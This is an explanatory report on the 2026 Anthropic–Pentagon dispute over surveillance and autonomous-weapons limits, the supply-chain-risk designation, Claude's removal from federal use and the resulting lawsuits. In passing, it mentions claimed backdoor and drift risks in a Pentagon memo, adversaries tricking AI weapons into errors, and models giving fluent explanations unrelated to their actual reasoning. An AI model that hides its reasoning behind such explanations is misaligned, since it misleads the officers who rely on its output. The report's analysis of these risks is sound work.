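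Five civil liberties groups, including the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, supported Anthropic on this point in the California case. In FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), they argued that the Pentagon could use a language model to infer people's politics, religion, medical conditions and sex lives from scattered purchased data, and to identify anonymous critics of the government "at mass scale". They concluded that any AI company could reasonably insist on its own limits until the law changed.

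The groups' main legal argument was about free speech, and they offered no evidence that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Their case that the law has gaps is stronger than any case that the Pentagon planned to exploit them.

### How good were the Pentagon's replies?

Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was already illegal. According to an account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a senior official added that the Pentagon had only ever issued lawful orders and that the military was responsible for using Anthropic's tools legally. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reported that the department also pointed to its own guidelines.

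"Illegal" is a fair description of wiretapping everyone in a city, but it is not clearly true of analyzing everyone's purchased location data.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, told Pentagon witnesses at a hearing that there was "really no law" on AI, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. But MeriTalk reported that her office said US law already protects people against domestic mass surveillance. Both statements are reasonable, since the general protections exist but Congress did not write them with AI in mind.

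Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can investigate the Pentagon, and the surveillance court reviews collection under FISA. But the court does not approve purchases from data brokers, and it has had trouble overseeing even the programs it does review. FIRE et al. noted that one of the court's judges admitted having difficulty getting full accounts of surveillance programs. They also cited a 2022 opinion in which the court described years of repeated FBI violations, including improper searches involving political donors. The court did find those violations, which counts in favor of oversight, but finding them years later does little for the people affected.

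The public may also wait a long time. In April 2026, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to declassify the court's March order on Section 702 within 15 days. By June 22, more than seven weeks later, the administration had apparently not released it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A better objection to Anthropic's restriction is that "mass surveillance" is vague. Michael and Amodei exchanged contract wording on surveillance, but little of it is public. The phrase Amodei complained about, "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", would not have made the limit clearer.

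Slotkin drafted the limit better in her bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the country without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The bill does not use the word "mass", so an analyst would need a reason connected to the particular person or group, however few people are involved. The test would apply to data from any source, including purchased data and public posts. The bill would also bar the Pentagon from using AI solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects.

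That wording would allow most counterintelligence. If the Pentagon suspects an engineer of spying, it can state its reasons and use AI to examine the engineer's contacts. But if it knows that someone is leaking secrets and has no suspect, it might want to search purchased data for any phone that visited both a weapons laboratory and a foreign consulate. Slotkin's test would probably forbid that search because it begins with everybody's phone. Amodei said he supported lawful counterintelligence, but a strict ban on bulk analysis would hinder some of that work.

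One solution is to allow such searches with outside approval. A court could authorize a narrow search for a stated purpose and require the agency to delete the records of everyone it did not flag. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill relies on approval within the Pentagon instead. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, the bill would bar using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI and notify Congress.

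### What has Congress done?

Closing the gap would take at least two changes to the law. Congress could require agencies to get a warrant before buying data that they would need a warrant to demand from a company. It could also limit how agencies use AI on records they already hold. The first change alone would still let agencies analyze public posts and incidentally collected messages in bulk.

Congress has come close to restricting data purchases. In July 2023, the House voted to stop the Pentagon from buying data that the Fourth Amendment protects, such as location information and internet records (EPIC, 2023). The provision did not become law. The House passed a broader bill on purchased data in 2024, and on May 13, 2026, its appropriations committee added similar language to a major funding bill, according to Demand Progress' *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data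 Brokers* (2026).

H.R. 7901, a surveillance reform bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a section on data brokers, but its heading mentions only purchases by federal law enforcement. A ban limited to law enforcement would still let military intelligence buy data from brokers. Another House proposal would put an official in charge of coordinating the intelligence agencies' purchases, and Biometric Update reported that this official's duties would include making the data more interoperable. That might reduce waste, but it would also make the records easier to combine.

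Limits on AI itself have moved further in the Senate than in the House. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that includes rules for military AI. *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) says the draft includes Slotkin's bill and ensures that "AI cannot be used to spy on the American people". *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the country.

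Slotkin may be overstating her success. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft mostly follows a different bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. A memo on the Reed and Coons bill, quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), described a ban on military AI "for mass surveillance of persons inside the United States". If Congress enacted that phrase without defining it, Pentagon lawyers would face the same vagueness that Michael disliked in Anthropic's contract.

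MeriTalk reported that the House passed its own defense bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled. Liang found that the House committee's version was less specific on military AI and deferred more to the Pentagon. One amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would have barred the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it. Agencies maintain that buying data requires no warrant, so the amendment might not have covered such purchases, which were Amodei's main example.

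Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these limits by late November. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters of Section 702 were by then trying to use the defense bill to renew it before the new Congress arrived. Wyden and other privacy advocates, who have long wanted a warrant requirement, opposed renewing it without major reforms. The bill meant to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI on Americans could therefore also extend the government's power to collect their messages without a warrant.

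## Would existing rules have kept humans in control of weapons?

Existing rules would have kept people involved in decisions about autonomous weapons, but they did not require a person to approve each attack. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, lets the Pentagon build and use weapons that choose their own targets if engineers test them and, in most cases, senior officials approve them. The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it, which Trump ordered it to do in June 2026. An any-lawful-use clause could therefore have allowed the use Anthropic wanted to rule out.

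### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) was in force during the January talks. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012. Under the 2023 version, a weapon is autonomous if it can pick and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on, even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected.

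A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets on its own, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group but a model of tank does not, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model it came across would be autonomous.

Weapons of both types must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not necessarily approval of every strike. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of desert, concludes that only enemy vehicles are there, and releases a drone to attack them for an hour. The commander has exercised judgment, even though nobody looks at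 the vehicles the drone picks. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and types of warfare.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed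 it.

Several kinds of weapon can skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, jamming being the obvious example

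Michael's scenario of drones attacking a base while its troops sleep closely fits the second exception, as long as someone supervises the laser. The Pentagon had already decided that such a defense didn't need special permission from its own leaders.

Unlike the approval rules, the testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Engineers must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. Changes made after the first operational tests must be tested too. A language model would be hard to test this way because its inputs can vary without limit. The rules are also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's wish to have new models in service within 30 days of release. A weapon that received a substantially different algorithm might need a new senior review.

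### How much do these rules restrain the Pentagon?

The directive restrains the Pentagon mainly through procedure. When the current version came out, a Pentagon official said that it does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The military may field a weapon that seeks out and attacks people if reviewers approve it.

The Pentagon can also bypass the reviewers. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who share responsibility for the reviews can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive them. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers, but they don't need congressional approval. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may also be able to bypass the reviews, because it can set aside requirements that don't come from statute.

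The public cannot easily tell how often officials have used the review. In March 2019, more than six years after Carter signed the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). This may only mean that the military wasn't building such weapons at the time. Congress has since asked for yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

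Because the definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes the word "intended", it can also cover weapons that could run without an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the military fields some such weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy. The military might need only a new order, and little or no engineering, to change how it uses them. The directive forbids commanders to do this without the senior approval, so the safeguard depends on commanders obeying the rule.

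Some evidence suggests that Pentagon staff do not always follow softer guidance about AI. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, surveyed 10 officials working on 10 military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that helps teach staff these principles had filled three of its 10 positions.

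Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles also come from a 2021 memo that isn't binding in the way the directive is. Still, the directive depends on the same sort of work, because it requires monitoring after systems are fielded.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. Just Security still described the update as pending in July, and no revised text seems to have become public since. Hegseth has to tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, so they may know more than the public does.

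Trump's instructions could support a looser directive or one fairly similar to the existing one. He complained that bureaucracy had slowed the adoption of AI and that competitors used autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". But he also required military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The update will probably drop the requirement that AI in weapons be "equitable", meaning that the department takes steps to minimize unintended bias. Hegseth rejected "equitable AI" by name in his January speech.

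Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, objected to the speed. His objections were practical, and someone who cared only about American power could share them. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. He added that an adversary could try to exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff assigned to civilian harm.

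Hegseth has meanwhile been reorganizing the military around drones. On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he hopes to establish by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A November 30 memo set January 7 as the deadline for sending Trump a choice of commander, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not legislate. The command's name is weak evidence that its weapons will be autonomous, because its stated mission is to build large numbers of cheap "unmanned" systems, a category that includes drones flown by pilots on the ground.

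Congress could make the directive harder to change by turning it into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that a Senate bill would do this for some of the testing rules but would leave "human judgment" undefined. The Pentagon would then have to follow those rules but could still decide how much human involvement was appropriate.

### Anthropic's argument about reliability

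Amodei objected that today's models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic did not ask for a permanent ban. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to prioritize research into making AI reliable, which is close to the work Amodei had offered to do with the Pentagon.

A model can be very accurate and still be dangerous in this role. Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are genuine targets, and classifies both targets and non-targets correctly 99 percent of the time. It flags 99 of the 100 targets, but also 1 percent of the 9,900 other objects, which is another 99. Half of the objects it flags for attack are therefore not targets, and could include a bus or an ambulance. These numbers are hypothetical and do not describe Claude or any real weapon.

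The table shows what happens to those 198 flags under different kinds of checking.

| Who checks the flags | Targets attacked | Non-targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or an officer who approves everything | 99 | 99 |
| An officer who catches half the errors and rejects no real target | 99 | About 50 |
| A separate check, also right 99 percent of the time, whose errors are unrelated to the system's | 98 | 1 |

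A good second check eliminates almost all the errors and loses one target. But this works only if the check's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, and an officer looking at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake.

The result also depends on how rare the targets are. If the system searches an enemy airfield with 100 targets and only 100 other objects, it hits 99 targets and one non-target, even if no one checks its choices. A commander can therefore make an imperfect weapon much safer by choosing where to release it, which is the best argument for the directive's rule that a weapon must stay within a set time and area.

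The Pentagon could fairly answer that the directive already deals with reliability, since a weapon that attacked 99 wrong objects should fail its tests. That would be enough if the testing were sure to be rigorous. But the directive requires "sufficient confidence" and the reduction of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and those terms are interpreted by Pentagon officials, who work for a secretary who has written that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Anthropic's restriction would have added an outside opinion from the people who know most about how Claude fails.

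### People make mistakes too

Soldiers misidentify targets, especially when they are tired or under fire. If people in the example were right 98 percent of the time, they would attack 198 non-targets, twice as many as the machine, so requiring a human decision would kill more innocent people.

This reply is correct in principle, and Amodei's position allows for it, because he accepts that autonomous weapons may one day be good enough. The disagreement is about whether they are good enough now. Tests could help settle this, but average error rates don't settle it completely, because a thousand drones running the same model could all make the same mistake at once, while a tired gunner makes only one. An enemy who discovers what confuses the model can also cause that mistake on purpose.

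Some attacks, such as dozens of missiles fired at a ship, come too fast for a person to approve each shot, so the ship needs a system that fires by itself. This is a strong argument against banning all automatic weapons, but it has little force against Anthropic's position, because Anthropic says it offered to exempt missile defense. Crewed bombers are a harder case because shooting one down can kill its crew, and it isn't clear from public accounts of the talks how Anthropic would have treated them.

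The argument from competition is harder to answer. China may build weapons that need no human approval, and an American drone that has to wait for approval could lose to one that doesn't. Jamming makes this worse, since a drone that loses its radio link can only act alone or do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* mentions that the United States might have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. It also notes that a growing number of countries and organizations want to regulate or ban them on ethical grounds.

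Competition is a good reason to develop autonomous weapons and test them thoroughly, but a much weaker reason to field one that doesn't work, because a weapon that attacks the wrong things helps the enemy. Competition also doesn't mean the weapon has to run on Claude, since a smaller model built to recognize vehicles might be enough.

### How narrow was the restriction?

Anthropic's restriction would have changed the outcome in very few cases. The table compares the restriction with the directive, using the company's own account of what it would allow.

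| Use | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude ranks sites, and an officer chooses one to attack | Probably does not apply, because the software is not a weapon | Allowed |
| A missile homes in on a tank that an operator selected | Allowed without senior review | Allowed |
| A supervised system shoots down drones attacking a base | Allowed without senior review | Allowed |
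| A drone finds and attacks people on its own | Allowed after senior review, or with a waiver | Banned |

The directive excludes more than the table shows, because it does not cover any autonomous cyber operations. Anthropic's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations.

The war with Iran showed how much the restriction still allowed. In March, the head of the Pentagon's AI office said Anthropic products were being used in operations there. The military was using Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. A model in Maven can influence what commanders attack without firing a weapon itself, and Anthropic had agreed to that kind of work.

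In June 2026 Amodei said that if the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that use would not have crossed Anthropic's lines. His statement was conditional, so it is not evidence that Claude played any part. If a person decided on the attack, he was interpreting the restriction correctly. The restriction concerned who makes the decision, and it did not require that person to have current information or to check what the model had contributed.

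If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, the list it gives an officer contains the same errors, and Anthropic is relying entirely on the officer to find them. Amodei's position makes sense only if officers usually catch those errors.

### Is a person's approval enough?

Approval can fail even when everyone follows the rules. In the example, an officer with an hour to review 198 flags gets about 18 seconds for each. That may be enough time to notice a mosque or a hospital on a map, but not to find out whether a warehouse changed hands last year. The officer may also have seen the system be right all week, and so have no particular reason to doubt the next flag.

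For weapons, the directive sensibly requires that operators be able to understand the controls and see what the system is doing, and that the technology be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A language model would have trouble meeting the explainability requirement, since it can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

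These rules probably don't cover the software that proposes targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that they should. It proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring a good deal of ordinary analysis under weapons rules, and an officer using a model to summarize reports might have to wait for a senior review. A narrower version could cover only software that names or ranks targets. Gallego raised a similar concern in his letter, asking how the new directive would guard against errors in AI targeting recommendations.

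The Pentagon could also test whether officers catch bad targets before approving them. During exercises, it could add sites it knows to be harmless to an officer's list and count how many the officer approves. The directive already requires something similar for autonomous weapons that go through senior review, since their controls and training must be shown to work before the weapons are fielded. It does not clearly require such a test for a program that only draws up the list.

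## What happened when the deadlock ended in February and March 2026?

The talks ended without a deal. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. But the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic for several days after Hegseth's announcement and kept using Claude for months.

### The warnings in mid-February

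In mid-February a senior administration official told Axios that "everything's on the table", including a complete break with Anthropic, though the military would need "an orderly replacement" first. Axios then reported that Hegseth was "close" to cutting ties and labeling the company a supply-chain risk. Companies that wanted military business would then have to certify that they did not use Claude in their own work. That could have affected many companies, since Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest American companies were customers.

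A senior Pentagon official told Axios that the department would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand". The official was anonymous, so the remark does not prove what Hegseth intended. But the official treated the label as a penalty about two weeks before anyone at the Pentagon wrote down a security reason for it.

### The meeting on February 24

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The first accounts came from unnamed sources, one of whom called the tone cordial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting and later provided better evidence by describing it in a sworn declaration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government did not dispute her description.

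According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but complained that other vendors had never raised them. He did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe or open to tampering. He gave the company until about 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses".

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

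### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The government routinely uses it for military supplies and used it to obtain ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. The use Hegseth had in mind was more unusual, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to change the terms.

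Experts disagreed about whether the law could do that, according to a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The government could have argued that the Act covers services as well as goods, so it could order unrestricted Claude as it would any other product. Anthropic could have answered that the regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. It says it has never offered anyone a model without a usage policy.

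Hegseth would also have faced a practical problem. If Claude itself declined a task, only Anthropic's engineers could train a version that accepted it, and it is hard to force people to do that work well.

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Judge Lin later made much the same point. They were mostly right. An official who really feared sabotage would hardly choose to use the Act, which would have kept Claude on classified networks and made an unwilling company go on supplying it. The threats make more sense as bargaining, since each made refusal worse for Anthropic. Still, a supplier can be both essential and risky, and heavy dependence on a company you distrust is a good reason to worry about it.

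Some critics thought the Pentagon should simply have found another supplier. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told The Washington Post that the solution was "to cancel the contract" and that going after Anthropic was a further escalation. Katie Sweeten, a former Justice Department liaison to the Pentagon, called the Defense Production Act threat "a literal nuclear option" that should worry other companies.

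### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon sent Anthropic what it called its best and final offer on Wednesday night, according to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*. Emil Michael said the department had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that already restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic replied that the offer was "paired with legalese" that let the military disregard the limits, CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported.

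Even without the legalese, this was a small concession, because a promise to acknowledge existing law would not stop the Pentagon from analyzing purchased data, which Amodei thought the law allowed. He told Michael by email that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", according to The Next Web (2026).

Amodei refused publicly on Thursday, February 26. He cited democratic values on surveillance and reliability on weapons, as he had in private. He said he would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He also argued that the restrictions had not harmed the Pentagon. As far as Anthropic knew, they had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude, and the company had never objected to a particular operation.

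"We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," Amodei wrote. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor and promised to keep Claude available for as long as a handover required.

That night Michael wrote on X that Amodei wanted "to try to personally control the US Military". Amodei had just offered in a statement to help the military replace him, which is hard to reconcile with that accusation.

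### The last clause in dispute

The two sides may have been closer on Friday than their public statements suggested. In earlier drafts, the Pentagon had qualified its commitments with phrases like "as appropriate". On Friday morning, Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team was ready to make a key concession on this wording, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarizes reporting by the Atlantic and The New York Times. Bulk data about Americans remained a central problem.

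Amodei gave a more specific account in an internal memo that leaked the following week. According to The Decoder, he wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". The memo is imperfect evidence, because Amodei wrote it in anger and soon said that it did not reflect his considered views. But it is consistent with the other reporting and with his public worry about purchased records.

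If he was right about the offer, the Pentagon had more or less accepted the weapons restriction by the end, even though Michael's best-known complaints were about missiles and drones. The remaining dispute was over a kind of surveillance that the Pentagon said it had no interest in conducting. The Pentagon may have had an innocent reason for wanting the phrase removed, since a badly drafted ban could have hindered counterintelligence. Neither side has published the full final draft, so it is hard to tell whether this ban was badly drafted.

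### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

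Hegseth's ban made little sense if read literally. Amazon, which supplied the military with cloud computing and had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, would have had to choose between them. Hegseth also said Anthropic would serve the Pentagon for up to six more months, but the military got most of its access to Claude through Palantir, a contractor that his order barred from dealing with Anthropic.

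The formal designation was much narrower. In a letter dated March 3, which Anthropic received the next day, Hegseth cited Section 3252, a procurement statute. The government's lawyers later said the designation excluded Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, from procurements involving national security systems. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under another law, Section 4713, and the two courts disagree about whether the government acted lawfully.

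| Action | Who had to comply | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Every federal agency | Stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar agencies |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Every company doing business with the military | End all commercial activity with Anthropic |
| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors, when buying for national security systems | Exclude Anthropic's products and services |
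| Removal memorandum, early March | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Under the formal designation, a company that made parts for fighter jets could still use Claude to write software for its civilian customers. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, pointed this out on March 5 and said the designation left the vast majority of Anthropic's customers unaffected. That was a fair reading of the letter, but Hegseth's post had reached a much larger audience, and contractors had to decide which to believe.

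### Michael's memorandum

Michael completed the memorandum justifying the designation on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the decision and called it "final". The government's records identify no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before that date, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Besides his technical claims about shutdowns, drift and backdoors, Michael argued that Anthropic had become more dangerous during the talks. He wrote that the situation began as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". In his account, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it claimed an "approval role" in operations. He said Anthropic then used the talks for its own publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that its leaders finally questioned the use of their technology during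 active military operations.

Most of this describes a negotiation going badly. The two sides were negotiating over stricter terms, and complaints in a newspaper cannot change how Claude behaves. Michael's evidence for the "approval role" was the disputed conversation about calling Anthropic for an exception.

The questions about a military operation come closest to a real security concern, but Michael accepted that the existing terms permitted the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before February 27 that Anthropic did not object to it.

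### "Very close"

On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract. He thanked Amodei for being fast and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached revised language, and said he hoped it would work because he was running out of time. That day, Anthropic received Hegseth's designation letter, which was dated March 3.

Lin had difficulty reconciling this email with the memorandum Michael had written two days earlier, in which he called Anthropic hostile and the risk unacceptable. Michael may have regarded the designation as pressure and expected to withdraw it once Anthropic signed, or he may have kept working on a deal while Hegseth pursued the punishment. Either way, he evidently did not think Anthropic was too dangerous to do business with.

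Amodei told investors that week that he was talking to the Pentagon "to try to deescalate the situation". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported on March 5 that negotiations had resumed.

Amodei's leaked memo probably made matters worse. The Information, a technology news site, published it on March 4. In it, he accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies" and wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". The next day he apologized for the tone and said he had written it within hours of the February 27 announcements. Michael later cited the article in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although it appeared after Hegseth had made the formal determination.

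It isn't clear what finally prevented an agreement. The email exchange described in Lin's order ends on March 4, and Lin does not quote the revised language. Anthropic filed its two lawsuits on March 9.

### How civilian agencies complied

Many civilian agencies acted within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub[contractor]". On Saturday, February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to use Claude.

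The Treasury Department followed on Monday, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, told teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI.

The housing finance regulator announced that it was dropping Claude completely, while the Pentagon, which had supposedly found the risk, kept using it in a war. That is odd for a security emergency. The simplest explanation is that civilian agencies could manage without Claude and the Pentagon could not yet.

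### Removing Claude from the military

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the department and its contractors to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to March 5. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it to March 6 and reports that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. The order was broader than the Section 3252 designation because it covered all the department's systems and networks, including those with no national security role.

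Davies later restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline from September 2 to September 29 in an almost identical memorandum dated April 2, which Breaking Defense obtained (*Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026). She also removed the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because Lin's preliminary injunction of March 26 had blocked the Section 3252 designation. The injunction left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI companies. Some contractors were still passing on the earlier wording. General Atomics told suppliers in April that the Pentagon had identified Claude as an unacceptable risk (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026).

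Davies allowed exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A unit had to show that the work was critical to national security, that no viable alternative existed and that it had a plan to reduce the risk. This was a sensible way to avoid disrupting a war, but it was backwards as protection against sabotage because it could leave Claude running where a failure would do the most damage.

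Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies buy from one another, so a customer may not know that a program relies on an Anthropic model. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors on July 9 to report any use of Claude by August 1 and remove it by September 1, four weeks before the department's deadline.

Palantir had a harder job with Maven. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the company had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude. A prompt written for one model may work poorly with another.

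On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its newest model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and the National Security Agency had begun using it, according to news reports cited by Lin. Five days before the announcement, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had ordered all its components to remove Anthropic's products. A model that finds weaknesses in software is valuable to an agency that defends networks, but the NSA's reported use of Mythos is also another sign that not all officials regarded Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

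By September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, Michael told reporters. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, according to Michael, the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael, who was not a neutral judge, also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". He admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of one's view of the dispute.

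Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit upheld the blacklisting on September 25, four days before the removal deadline. In October, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

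## Was it lawful to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk?

The courts disagree. Hegseth labeled Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each decision. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August 2026 that the label under Section 3252 was illegal and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 in September that the label under Section 4713 was lawful and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, because it needs only one valid label to do so.

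### Why there are two cases

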